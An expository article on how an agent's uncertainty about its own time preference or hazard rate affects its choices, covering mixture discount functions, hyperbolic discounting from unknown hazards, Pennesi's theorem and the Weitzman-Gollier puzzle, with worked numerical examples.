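# How uncertainty about one's own time preference shapes an agent's instrumental choices

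## What does it mean not to know one's own time preference?

Time preference is how much more an agent values a benefit that comes soon than the same benefit later. The agent may be a person, a government or a computer program. Most theories of choice over time assume that an agent knows its own time preference, but often it does not. A saver may not know how long she will live, a borrower may not know how impatient he will feel next year, and a government may not know how much weight it ought to give to people born next century. This uncertainty matters most for instrumental choices, which an agent makes because of what they allow it to do later, such as saving, gathering information or staying in existence. Economists, decision theorists and researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward) have worked on parts of the problem.

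### Weights on the future

The usual way of writing down a time preference is the discounted-utility model, which the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes how quickly economists adopted it, although Samuelson himself called its central assumption "completely arbitrary". In the model, an agent multiplies each period's utility by a weight and adds up the results. The discount function D(t) gives the weight on utility t periods ahead, with D(0) = 1. If each period's weight is the same fraction γ of the previous period's, then D(t) = γᵗ. Economists call this exponential discounting, and γ is the agent's discount factor. A higher γ means more patience.

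| Yearly factor | D(0) | D(1) | D(2) | D(3) | D(10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.903 | 0.857 | 0.599 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.001 |

The discount rate is the speed at which the weight falls. For a constant factor it equals −ln γ, so it is about 0.051 a year in the first row and 0.693 in the second. (Samuelson's model writes the factor as 1/(1 + ρ), which gives rates of 0.053 and 1 for the same weights.)

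An agent's horizon is the last period in which anything counts for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes tasks that last a fixed number of steps, tasks that end when the agent reaches a final state, and tasks that go on forever with discounted rewards. Discounting keeps the total reward finite in an endless task. With a discount factor of γ, one unit of utility every year, starting now, is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, which is 20 units when γ is 0.95 and 2 units when γ is 0.5. An agent with no last period can therefore still have an effective horizon, as *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) calls it, and neglect rewards far beyond it.

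People have many reasons to care less about a later benefit, including the risk that it never arrives. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" to cover all of these reasons and reserve "time preference" for preferring immediate utility to delayed utility. Pure time preference, in this narrow sense, is caring less about utility only because it comes later.

An agent that does not know γ may not know whether an experiment is worth making, even if it has the odds exactly right. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, analyse a simple case. An agent can pull a safe lever, which always yields the same known amount, or try another lever that yields 1 every time if it is good and nothing if it is bad. One pull reveals which. Suppose (the figures are not theirs) that the safe lever yields 0.5 and the other has a 30 percent chance of being good. Trying the other lever lowers the expected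 payoff on that pull by 0.2, but gives the agent a 30 percent chance of gaining an extra 0.5 on every later pull, or 0.15 a pull on average. If γ is 0.95 per pull, those later gains are worth 0.15 × 19 = 2.85 now, and the agent should try the lever. If γ is 0.5, they are worth 0.15 × 1 = 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 lost, and the agent should keep to the safe lever.

### Why a constant risk of ending looks like impatience

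In 1834 the Scottish economist John Rae observed that people in dangerous trades and unhealthy climates save little: "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals" (quoted in Frederick et al.). A sailor may save little because he doubts he will live to spend the money, and need not be impatient by temperament.

The hazard rate measures that doubt as the chance per unit of time that the agent, or the reward, ceases to exist, given that it has lasted so far. Fedus and colleagues, following a 1998 paper by Sozou, start from the survival function s(t), the probability that the agent still exists at time t, and define the hazard rate as the rate at which ln s(t) falls. If the hazard rate is a known constant λ, then s(t) = e^(−λt). Setting γ = e^(−λ) gives s(t) = γᵗ, the exponential discount function again.

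Suppose an agent with no pure time preference has a 5 percent chance of ceasing to exist each year. The chance that it lives to collect a reward at year 3 is 0.95³, or 0.857, so a reward of 10 units then has an expected value of 8.57. An immortal agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 also values it at 8.57. The two agents agree at every other date as well, so they rank all plans the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025) state as a lemma that an endless task with discount factor γ is equivalent to an undiscounted task that has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step. They trace the result to a 1970 book by Derman.

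The equivalence holds only in expectation, as Ribera Borrell and colleagues point out. Out of a thousand mortal agents, about 857 will get the full 10 units at year 3 and the rest will get nothing, whereas every immortal agent gets 10. An agent that dislikes gambling with its lifetime total would not regard the two situations as the same. The equivalence also requires a risk that the agent cannot influence. The proof by Fedus and colleagues applies the same risk to every action in every situation, but in many real tasks the agent's actions affect how long it survives. A traveller can lower a hazard by paying for a safer road, but this does not make the traveller less impatient.

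Hazard and pure time preference can occur together. A 3 percent yearly risk of ending combined with a pure factor of 0.98 gives 0.97 × 0.98, again about 0.95. Choices between dated rewards reveal only the product, so an agent that studied its own past choices could not tell how much of its discounting came from hazard and how much from pure time preference. Tannira and Bettencourt add that a reward may also lose value against a moving standard, as money does under inflation. They report that discount rates predicted from mortality alone are ten to a hundred times smaller than those measured in humans and animals, so something else must produce most of the discounting people show.

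### A fact, a taste or a norm

Since different things can lie behind a discount rate, an agent can be ignorant of it in different ways.

Sometimes an agent is unsure how to discount because it doesn't know a fact about the world. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of a lender whose debtor may default and an animal whose food store others may raid. If the lender knew the chance of default per month, she could discount the repayment exponentially and charge interest to match. If she doesn't know it, she is unsure how to discount the loan, even if she is sure of her own tastes. Similarly, a tenant who doesn't know when the lease will end is unsure what horizon to plan for. More evidence helps in both cases. The lender, for example, can look at how similar borrowers behaved. Until she has that evidence, she has to weigh several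 possible hazard rates, which is one way to arrive at hyperbolic discounting, where the discount rate falls with delay.

A future change in patience is different, because there may not yet be a fact about it to discover. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, model a person who signs a long-term credit contract without knowing how impatient he will be later. Each period he draws a new discount factor, which he learns only when that period arrives. He can also be wrong about the odds. In one version, he expects to be patient some of the time, but the lenders know he will be impatient every time. Experience might not correct him, because he always thought an impatient draw was possible. He still plans what to do after each possible draw and then follows that plan.

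The remaining kind of doubt is about which rate one *ought* to use. An official may have to decide whether to pay for a sea wall that will mostly protect people not yet born. She may know the engineering, the likely lifetime of the town and her own feelings, and still not know whether a benefit to those people should count for less because it comes later. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys this debate, mainly as it applies to climate policy, and treats the choice of discount function as a contested ethical question. The choice makes a large difference over long periods. After a century, a pure rate of 0.1 percent a year leaves a benefit with about 90 percent of its weight, and a rate of 1.5 percent leaves it with about 22 percent.

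Public arguments about discounting are partly about factors other than time preference. The standard formula for discounting future *consumption*, as opposed to utility, is r = ρ + ηg. Here ρ is the pure rate of time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With ρ = 0, η = 1.5 and growth of 2 percent, the official should discount consumption at 3 percent a year, even with no impatience. Growth can be forecast, but choosing ρ and η requires ethical judgment. Millner notes in *Non-paternalistic social discounting* that experts remain divided on these values almost a century after Frank Ramsey set out the problem in 1928. Disagreement over them largely explains why the economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus gave such different advice on climate policy in 2007.

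An argument might settle the official's doubt, but no measurement will, and she may have to decide whether to build the wall while still unsure. A later paper, *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (Millner, 2020), studies planners in this state of mind, who are "insecure in their current normative judgments" and think they may come to hold others.

What an agent should do depends heavily on whether it gets resolution, meaning that it learns which discount rate or horizon is its own before it must choose. The lender may get resolution through research and the borrower by waiting, but the official has no assurance of getting it.

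### An agent with two possible factors

In an invented example, an agent's yearly discount factor is either 0.95 or 0.5, with equal probability. The factor never changes, unlike the borrower's, which changes every period. At date 0 the agent compares 10 units of utility at date 1 with 16 units at date 3.

If the agent knew that its factor was 0.95, it would value the early reward at 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 and the late one at 16 × 0.857 = 13.7, so it would wait. If it knew that its factor was 0.5, it would value the early reward at 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the late one at 16 × 0.125 = 2, so it would take the early reward. The two rewards are worth the same when 10γ = 16γ³, which gives a factor of about 0.79. Both possible factors are well away from 0.79, so the agent would have a clear choice if it knew which one it had.

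The patient type loses 4.2 units, as valued at date 0, if it takes the early reward, and the impatient type loses 3 if it waits. Comparing these losses assumes that a unit of utility at date 0 means the same to both types. The assumption doesn't matter while each type decides for itself, but it matters once one agent has to weigh the two possibilities against each other.

The same numbers fit all three kinds of ignorance. The agent may have no pure time preference but face either a 5 or a 50 percent risk of ending each year. It may be about to discover how patient it is. Or it may be torn between two ethical views, one of which, rather extremely, halves the weight of utility with every year of delay. So far, the decision is only a choice between two dated rewards. It becomes partly instrumental once the agent can give up some reward to postpone the decision, look for evidence about its type,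 or restrict its later choices.

### Can a person be unsure of her own patience?

Uncertainty about a hazard is easy to accept, since hardly anyone knows how long they will live. Moral uncertainty about the right discount rate is almost as easy to accept, since experts have long disagreed about it. Uncertainty about one's own taste is harder to accept, because people presumably know how impatient they feel. In *Uncertain discount and hyperbolic preferences*, Pennesi (2017) raises a version of this objection to earlier models, arguing that outside finance it is hard to justify simply assuming that a person's discount factor is uncertain.

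Pennesi proposes that a person's patience depends on facts the person does not yet know. The person has a definite discount factor for each possible state of the world. To evaluate a plan, she calculates its value in each state using that state's discount factor, then averages the values, weighting each by how probable she thinks that state is.

In the paper's example, someone must choose between a payment worth 4 units of utility today and one worth 7 in a week. She has an even chance of getting a permanent job offer. If it comes, she will be patient, with a daily discount factor of 0.99; if it does not, her factor will be 0.3. The later payment would be worth about 6.5 to her today if she were sure of the offer, so she would wait, but almost nothing if she were sure of no offer. Because she doesn't know, she averages the two values, gets about 3.3, and takes the payment today. Her uncertainty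 is an ordinary kind, about the job rather than her own feelings. Pennesi borrows the link between income and patience from the economist Irving Fisher, who in 1930 also named life expectancy, habit, self-control and even fashion among the influences on impatience. Uncertainty about any of these would make the discount factor uncertain too.

This seems a good reply to the objection, but the example shows less than it might appear to. A daily discount factor of 0.3 implies extreme impatience. More seriously, a job offer changes how badly a person needs money as well as how patient she is, and the example excludes the first effect by giving each payment the same utility in both states. Without the job, she may take the early payment because her rent is due. In Tannira and Bettencourt's model, people close to subsistence can barely save and would look extremely impatient on standard measures,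 although their pure time preference is no higher than anyone else's. So the job-seeker may know her pure time preference quite well and still be unsure how she will trade money now against money later.

Chatterjee and Garrett call random discount factors quite common in macroeconomics and finance, and their own model extends the idea to consumer credit. But popularity among modellers is weak evidence about what people are actually unsure of. Higashi, Hyogo and Takeoka (2009), in *Subjective random discounting and intertemporal choice*, offer a firmer basis. They set out axioms on choice that hold for a person who believes her discount factors will change at random, and they show that her choices uniquely determine those beliefs. These choices are between sets of later options, because a person who does not know how patient she will be has a reason to keep more than one option open.

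## Why does averaging over discount rates make the far future count for more?

An agent that does not know its own discount rate can value each reward under every possible rate and then average those values by probability, as Pennesi's job-seeker does. Even if every possible rate is constant, the average weight falls by a smaller and smaller percentage with each added period of delay. The agent therefore gives distant rewards much more weight than it would if it knew its rate to be the mean of the possible ones.

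### Averaging the weights

Suppose the agent's discount rate is a constant λ, but the agent does not know which constant. If the rate is λ, a unit of utility t years ahead is worth e^(−λt) now. If the agent gives probability p₁ to the rate λ₁, p₂ to λ₂ and so on, the expected value of that unit is

D(t) = p₁e^(−λ₁t) + p₂e^(−λ₂t) + … = E[e^(−λt)].

An agent whose yearly discount factor is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.5 has the mixture discount function D(t) = ½ × 0.95ᵗ + ½ × 0.5ᵗ.

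| Delay t in years | D(t) | Share of D(t) due to the factor 0.95 | Factor for the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.725 |
| 1 | 0.725 | 66% | 0.795 |
| 2 | 0.576 | 78% | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.491 | 87% | 0.893 |
| 5 | 0.403 | 96% | 0.933 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 99.8% | 0.949 |

In the first year, the agent discounts by the average of its two factors, 0.725. But the impatient possibility loses half its weight every year, while the patient one loses only a twentieth. After ten years, almost all of D(t) comes from the patient possibility, so the agent discounts the eleventh year by a factor of about 0.949, close to the patient factor of 0.95.

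The same thing happens with any set of rates. The discount rate at delay t is −D′(t)/D(t), which works out as

r(t) = w₁(t)λ₁ + w₂(t)λ₂ + …, where wᵢ(t) = pᵢe^(−λᵢt) / D(t).

The weights w add up to 1, so r(t) is an average of the possible rates. At t = 0 the weights equal the probabilities. As t grows, the high rates lose weight fastest and the average moves toward the lowest rate. Differentiating once more shows that r(t) falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under the weights w, so it never rises, and it keeps falling as long as more than one rate has any weight. In the example, r(t) falls from 0.372 to 0.052 over ten years.

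This changes the agent's choices. To the agent, 10 units at date 1 are worth 7.25 and 16 units at date 3 are worth 7.86, so it prefers to wait. If both rewards were a year closer, it would compare 10 units now with 16 × 0.576 = 9.2 and take the earlier one. Neither type would switch if it knew its discount factor, because moving both rewards by a year multiplies both values by the same number.

The averaging agent values a unit of utility twenty years out at 0.179, while an agent that knew its factor to be 0.725 would value it at 0.0016, less than a hundredth as much. The patient type would value it at 0.358, so the far future counts for more only in comparison with an agent that has the average factor. This is because e^(−λt) is a convex function of λ, so lowering the rate by some amount adds more to the weight than raising it by the same amount takes away. Even an unlikely low rate eventually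 supplies most of the weight. If the factor of 0.95 had a probability of only 1 percent, it would supply more than half of D(t) from the eighth year on.

The reasoning above is arithmetic about expected values. Whether an agent *ought* to average this way is a separate question, on which the economists Martin Weitzman and Christian Gollier disagreed.

### From unknown hazards to a hyperbola

With a continuous range of possible rates, the sum becomes an integral over a prior, the agent's probability distribution for λ. Sozou's 1998 paper considered an animal with no pure time preference that faces a constant but unknown hazard rate. Suppose its prior is exponential with mean k, so that the density at λ is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Low hazards are then the most likely, and high ones are progressively rarer. As Fedus and colleagues recount, the result is exactly the hyperbola that psychologists fit to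 choices by people and pigeons:

D(t) = ∫₀^∞ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ

= (1/k) ∫₀^∞ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ

= (1/k) / (1/k + t)

= 1/(1 + kt).

The discount rate at delay t is k/(1 + kt). It starts at k and has halved by t = 1/k, which is 20 years if k is 5 percent a year.

Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), explain the falling rate without calculus. A choice between a reward at date T and a larger one at a later date only matters if neither reward has disappeared before T. So the agent should use the hazard it would expect after reaching T with both rewards intact. The longer they have lasted, the lower that expected hazard is, since a high hazard would probably have destroyed them already. (This is a judgment made in advance, and how the agent's plans hold up as it really does survive is a separate matter.)

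The exponential prior belongs to the gamma family, which has a second parameter, the shape n, for how concentrated the prior is. With mean k, the density is proportional to λ^(n−1)e^(−nλ/k). Multiplying it by e^(−λt) only replaces n/k in the exponent by n/k + t, so the integral is the ratio of the two normalising constants, (n/k)ⁿ / (n/k + t)ⁿ. Hence

D(t) = (1 + kt/n)^(−n).

Tannira and Bettencourt use this form and point out that a shape of n = 1 gives Sozou's hyperbola, while exponential discounting returns as n grows without limit and the prior shrinks to a single rate. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) treats the same family as a rule for charging interest. With n = 1, the agent discounts at simple interest for the whole delay. With n = 2, it applies simple interest over half the delay, then again over the other half. As n grows without limit, this becomes continuous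 compounding, which is exponential discounting.

An agent might also think that every rate between 0 and 2k is equally likely. Integrating e^(−λt) over that range and dividing by 2k gives an average discount factor of (1 − e^(−2kt))/(2kt). The table compares these beliefs and one that allows only two possible rates. The mean rate k is 0.05 a year in every row.

| Belief about the rate | D(t) | D(10) | D(100) |
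|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly k | e^(−kt) | 0.607 | 0.007 |
| Gamma with shape 4 | (1 + kt/4)^(−4) | 0.624 | 0.039 |
| Uniform from 0 to 2k | (1 − e^(−2kt))/(2kt) | 0.632 | 0.100 |
| Exponential (gamma with shape 1) | 1/(1 + kt) | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 0.01 or 0.09, equally likely | ½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.09t) | 0.656 | 0.184 |

At ten years the beliefs give nearly the same weight, because at short delays only the mean rate matters much. At a hundred years the highest weight in the table is about 27 times the weight in the first row. At a thousand years the order changes again, and the two-rate belief gives a weight of about 0.00002 while the exponential prior gives 0.02. Over very long delays the weight depends on how much probability the agent gives to rates close to zero, and it probably has little evidence about those rates.

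Unlike exponential discounting, Sozou's hyperbola also gives an infinite value to one unit of utility a year forever, because the exponential prior makes hazard rates near zero too likely. The uniform prior has the same problem, and the gamma prior avoids it only if its shape parameter is above 1. An agent with an exponential or uniform prior could not rank two endless streams by comparing their totals, which is one purpose of discounting.

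The defect disappears if the agent also has some known impatience. Wei and Wei (2024), in *Irreversible investment under weighted discounting*, give a general hyperbola that amounts to (1 + kt/n)^(−n) multiplied by e^(−φt). Here φ can be read as a known rate of pure time preference, and the other factor as the effect of an uncertain hazard. The overall discount rate then falls toward φ but never below it, so uncertainty about the hazard cannot make an agent more patient than it would be if certain to survive.

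### Which discount functions are mixtures?

Only some falling curves are averages of exponentials. Differentiating e^(−λt) multiplies it by −λ, so its successive derivatives alternate in sign, starting with a negative. Averaging preserves these signs. Mathematicians call a function with this pattern completely monotone. Sergei Bernstein proved the harder converse in the late 1920s, and *Failure of Smooth Pasting Principle and Nonexistence of Equilibrium Stopping Rules* (Tan, Wei and Zhou, 2018) restates the result for discount functions. A discount function is an average of exponentials if and only if it is continuous, has derivatives of every order at all positive delays, and is completely monotone.

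Most of the curves that economists use pass this test. One of them is exp(e^(−ct) − 1). Expanding it as a power series shows that it is the mixture for an agent that thinks its rate is 0, c, 2c, 3c and so on, with the probabilities of a Poisson distribution of mean 1. The rate 0 has a probability of 0.37, so the weight on the future never drops below 0.37. Another is exp(−atᵏ), but only for positive k up to 1. Tan and colleagues wrongly list it as a mixture for every positive k. With k = 2, for example, its second derivative is negative near t = 0, so it fails the test.

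The theorem implies that anyone who discounts by a completely monotone function chooses between dated rewards exactly *as if* unsure of a constant rate, which makes the uncertainty explanation very flexible, perhaps too flexible. Each such function corresponds to just one prior, so an observer could infer the agent's beliefs from it if the discounting really came from uncertainty about the rate. But the function's shape is not evidence that it does. *Equilibria for Time-inconsistent Regular-singular Control Problems with Non-exponential Discount* (2026) uses a mixture of two rates to represent a firm with two groups of shareholders, each of which may be certain of its own rate.

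*Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) retells an example from Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv. Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience has one of 0.8. They can have 10 units each today or 15 each tomorrow, and they choose by adding up their discounted utilities. The total is 20 for today and 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 for tomorrow, so they take the 10. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they prefer the 15. A single person with an even chance of being Constantine or Patience would discount in the same way as the couple.

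### Pennesi's theorem and the job offer

According to the first theorem in *Uncertain discount and hyperbolic preferences*, any amount of uncertainty about the discount factor produces diminishing impatience. The impatience index I(t) = D(t)/D(t + 1) is the number of units at t + 1 that make up for the loss of one unit at t. The theorem states that I(t) falls at every delay if and only if at least two states of the world with positive probability have different discount factors.

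The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a short proof that I(t) never increases with t. If γ is the uncertain discount factor, then E[γᵗ⁺¹]² ≤ E[γᵗ] × E[γᵗ⁺²], with equality only if γ is the same in every state. Dividing through gives I(t + 1) ≤ I(t). The theorem covers plans whose payoffs do not depend on the state, and Pennesi requires every discount factor to be positive.

The job-seeker, whose daily discount factor is 0.99 if she gets an offer and 0.3 if she doesn't, chose 4 units of utility today over 7 in a week. The average weight on a payment in seven days is ½ × 0.99⁷ + ½ × 0.3⁷ = 0.466. If both payments are delayed by a week, she prefers the 7 units. The average weight at fourteen days is ½ × 0.99¹⁴ + ½ × 0.3¹⁴ = 0.434, so the earlier payment is worth 4 × 0.466 = 1.86 and the later one 7 × 0.434 = 3.04.

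Waiting an extra week is worthwhile only if that week preserves at least 4/7, or 57 percent, of a payment's value. The first week preserves 47 percent and the second preserves 93 percent. If there is no offer, both payments are almost worthless to her once they are a week away, so her choice depends almost entirely on what she would want if the offer came. Delaying both payments by a single day would be enough to reverse her choice, since they would then be worth 2.58 and 3.23 to her. If she knew whether the offer was coming, delaying both payments equally would not change her choice.

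The example is close to a special case that resembles quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a well-known model of impulsiveness associated with the economist David Laibson. In that model, the weights are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on, with the factor β applied once to every period after the present. Suppose that with probability p the agent's factor is δ, and otherwise it is a number ε very close to zero. Then D(t) = pδᵗ + (1 − p)εᵗ, which is 1 at t = 0 and almost exactly pδᵗ afterwards, so p corresponds to β. Pennesi's illustration is a person who values later payments before dangerous surgery. With a 90 percent chance of survival and a yearly factor of 0.95 after that, the weights are 1, 0.855, 0.812 and 0.772. The weight falls by 14.5 percent in the first year and by 5 percent in each later year.

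Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, describes the same pattern with promises. Some promises are good and some are worthless, and the listener cannot tell which is which. Putting off a reward from today to next week exposes her to the risk of a worthless promise, but putting it off another week adds no more of that risk. In both examples the drop comes from risk rather than weak self-control. If ε is zero, the strict form of Pennesi's theorem does not apply, and the agent's impatience diminishes once and then stays constant.

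Weitzman showed in 1998 that an agent unsure of its discount rate should use the lowest possible rate for the far future, but this result depends on each possible discount function being exponential. Anchugina and colleagues consider an agent that is sure it discounts hyperbolically, by 1/(1 + ht), but unsure of h. Over long delays, it behaves as if h were the harmonic mean of the possible values, which is the reciprocal of their average reciprocal. If h is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09, the harmonic mean is 0.018. This is well below the ordinary mean of 0.05 but clearly above the lowest value, because a hyperbola with a high h never becomes negligible compared with one with a low h.

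### Rates that change over time

So far the agent has had one rate that never changes. Suppose instead that it draws a new discount factor each year, 0.95 or 0.5 with equal probability, independently of earlier draws. The expected product of independent factors is the product of their expectations, so D(t) = 0.725ᵗ. This is exponential discounting at the average factor, with no diminishing impatience and no extra weight on the far future. This agent may be just as unsure about next year as the agent in the running example, but its patient and impatient years average out. Low rates come to dominate only when the uncertainty is about a rate that persists from year to year.

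Farmer and Geanakoplos (2009), in *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational*, study a rate that changes but keeps a memory of where it has been. Their agents cannot be sure of their own future one-period discount rates. If r₁, r₂ and so on are those rates, the discount function is

D(t) = E[e^(−(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ))],

an average over all the paths that the rate might take. They conclude that hyperbolic discounting can then be rational and exponential discounting irrational. One such process is a geometric random walk, in which the rate rises or falls by random percentages. For that case, *Statistical analysis and stochastic interest rate modelling for valuing the future* (2019) reports that D(t) may eventually shrink only in proportion to 1/√t, which is even slower than Sozou's hyperbola.

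A rough argument explains the square root. On paths where the rate is high for a long time, the weight on the far future soon vanishes, so nearly all of D(t) comes from paths on which the rate has stayed low. The chance that a random walk has never risen above its starting point shrinks as 1/√t. For a walk that moves up or down on the toss of a fair coin, that chance is about 8 percent after 100 tosses and 4 percent after 400.

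The effect is weaker if the rate tends to return to a normal level. Geanakoplos and Farmer (2013), in *Uncertain growth and the value of the future*, examined interest rates and inflation in 14 countries over hundreds of years and found long periods of negative real interest rates in all of them. They therefore chose a model in which the rate fluctuates around a positive mean m and can go below zero. Over a long period of t years, the sum of the rates, X, is normally distributed with mean mt and variance of about vt, where v depends on how widely the rate swings and how slowly it returns. The average of e^(−X) is then about e^(−mt + vt/2), so the long-run discount rate is m − v/2. This rate is always below the mean rate, and it is zero or negative if the swings are large enough. Because it is constant, the agent discounts exponentially again at long delays.

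These histories are good evidence that market interest rates wander, but poor evidence about whether one person's patience does. Patience that varies with mood would be closer to independent draws, while patience that depends on a lasting change of circumstances would be closer to the random walk.

### An uncertain deadline

Uncertainty about a horizon can have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent has no pure time preference, and the last period in which anything counts for it is equally likely to be the present one or any of the next nine. A reward t periods ahead counts only if that last period has not passed by then, so D(t) = 1 − t/10.

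| Delay t | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D(t) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Chance that this period is the last, if the agent reaches it | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |

The hazard rises because fewer possible deadlines are left, so the agent becomes *more* impatient about distant delays. It prefers 11.5 units next period to 10 now, since 11.5 × 0.9 is 10.35. If both rewards are delayed by seven periods, the 10 units are worth 3 and the 11.5 are worth 2.3, so it prefers the earlier reward.

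This does not contradict the earlier results, because each possible deadline gives a weight of 1 up to the deadline and 0 after it, rather than an exponential curve. An average of exponentials never reaches zero, whereas this D(t) does so at ten periods. Halevy proves the general rule that an agent with constant pure time preference shows diminishing impatience if and only if the hazard it faces, given its uncertainty, falls over time. Any discount function that falls from 1 to 0, including Sozou's hyperbola, is the survival curve of some random deadline, so we can't tell just from an agent's uncertainty about its horizon whether its impatience grows or shrinks with delay.

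Human lifespans combine the two effects. People do not know how frail they are, which lowers the expected hazard with age, but ageing itself raises it. In Halevy's model, a person's hazard is her unknown frailty multiplied by e^(bt), where b is the speed of ageing, and her prior over frailty is a gamma distribution. The expected hazard falls if b is smaller than the variance of the prior divided by its mean. For an exponential prior, that ratio is the mean hazard at the start.

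The condition is hard to meet for actual deaths, although Halevy presents this as a realistic demographic model. Tannira and Bettencourt's curve of human mortality has an ageing rate of 0.09 a year and a hazard near 0.06 percent at age 20. With an exponential prior, a 20-year-old's uncertainty about her frailty would outweigh ageing only if she expected a hazard of more than 9 percent a year. Halevy does cite surveys in which people judge their chance of reaching a given age quite accurately and then overestimate their chance of living on to a still older one, which may mean that they revise their beliefs about frailty a good deal. The argument works better for promises, which Halevy's framework also covers, because they do not age as people do. A debtor who has paid on time for ten years is probably more likely to do so in the eleventh than a new debtor is in the first.

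## Is averaging the discount functions the right response?

An agent that averages discount functions adds up values calculated under different discount rates, so it needs a unit that means the same under all of them. The mixture discount function sets D(0) = 1 for every rate, so its unit is a unit of utility now. An agent that used a unit of utility at a later date could reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the far future.

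### The date at which the units match

Suppose an agent's discount rate is either 1 or 5 percent a year, with equal probability, and it can give up one unit of utility now for a larger amount in 200 years. It would require at least e² ≈ 7.4 units if it knew the rate was 1 percent, and at least e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 if it knew the rate was 5 percent.

If the agent averages present values, a unit in 200 years is worth ½ × 0.1353 + ½ × 0.00005 = 0.0677 units now. It therefore asks for 14.8 units in year 200 in exchange for one unit now, as it would with a known rate of 1.35 percent. If it averages future values, a unit now is worth ½ × 7.4 + ½ × 22,026 = 11,017 units in year 200, so it asks for that many, as it would with a known rate of 4.65 percent.

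The agent could also match the units at some year s between now and year T. A unit at year T is then worth E[e^(−λ(T − s))] / E[e^(λs)] units now.

| Year at which the units match | Units needed in year 200 | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.8 | 1.35% |
| 100 | 403 | 3.00% |
| 200 | 11,017 | 4.65% |

Moving the common unit from now to year 200 multiplies the values under the 1 percent rate by 7.4 and those under the 5 percent rate by 22,026. This doesn't change how either rate ranks plans, because all the values under a given rate are multiplied by the same positive number. But it makes the 5 percent rate dominate the average.

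If the two rates are possible hazard rates and the agent has no pure time preference, it doesn't face this choice. A reward it lives to collect has the same utility at any date, and the agent's chance of living for 200 years is 0.0677. Averaging present values therefore gives the agent's expected utility. For other kinds of doubt about the discount rate, matching the units now needs a further argument.

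### The Weitzman-Gollier puzzle

Economists came to this problem through uncertainty about the return on capital. If capital earns a rate r, then e^(−rt) invested now grows to one unit in t years, so a sure unit in t years is worth e^(−rt) now. Weitzman argued in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) that someone who doesn't know r should average the discount factors e^(−rt), not the rates. The effective rate then falls toward the lowest possible one as t grows.

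Gollier (working paper 2003, journal version 2004), in *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy*, reversed the argument. His example compares a project that earns a certain 1 percent with a capital market that earns either 0 or 5 percent, with equal probability. After 200 years, one unit invested is worth about 7 in the project and either 1 or about 17,000 in the market. An investor who cares only about the average would choose the market, and the return they require from a safe project rises with the horizon toward the highest possible market rate. But Gollier wrote that "we are both wrong", because neither rule rests on anyone's actual preferences.

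Buchholz (2014) explains in *Discounting in an Uncertain World* that the two rules address different questions. Gollier asks how much to invest now to get one unit *on average* later. With rates of 1 and 5 percent over 200 years, the answer is 1/11,017 of a unit. Weitzman asks how much to invest on average to get one unit *for certain*. The investor learns the rate and then sets aside either 0.1353 or 0.00005 units, which averages 0.0677. The risk falls on future people in Gollier's case and on present people in Weitzman's.

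Gollier and Weitzman then proposed a joint solution in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). They start from expected utility. A small project is worth doing if its benefit at date t, multiplied by the expected marginal utility of consumption at t, exceeds its cost multiplied by the expected marginal utility of consumption now. (Marginal utility is the utility of one extra unit of consumption.) They assume that people, after learning r, adjust their saving until they can no longer gain by moving consumption between dates. This implies that marginal utility now equals e^(rt) times marginal utility at t.

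Substituting this condition into the test gives, depending on how it is done, either Weitzman's formula, with each scenario's probability reweighted by marginal utility now, or Gollier's, with each probability reweighted by marginal utility at t. The two formulas give the same rate because they come from the same test, and that rate falls over time toward the lowest possible one.

If utility is the logarithm of consumption, people consume the same amount now whether they learn that r is 1 or 5 percent, so Weitzman's probabilities need no adjustment and his rate of 1.35 percent is exactly right. Gollier's probabilities do need adjusting, because in 200 years people would be about 3,000 times richer at 5 percent than at 1 percent, and an extra unit of consumption would be worth about 3,000 times less to them. The adjustment lowers the probability of the 5 percent scenario to 0.03 percent and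 the average future value from 11,017 to 14.8. If extra consumption loses value faster than under logarithmic utility (η = 2, with a pure rate of 1 percent), people also cut their present consumption when they learn that returns are low, and the effective rate over 200 years is about 1.05 percent.

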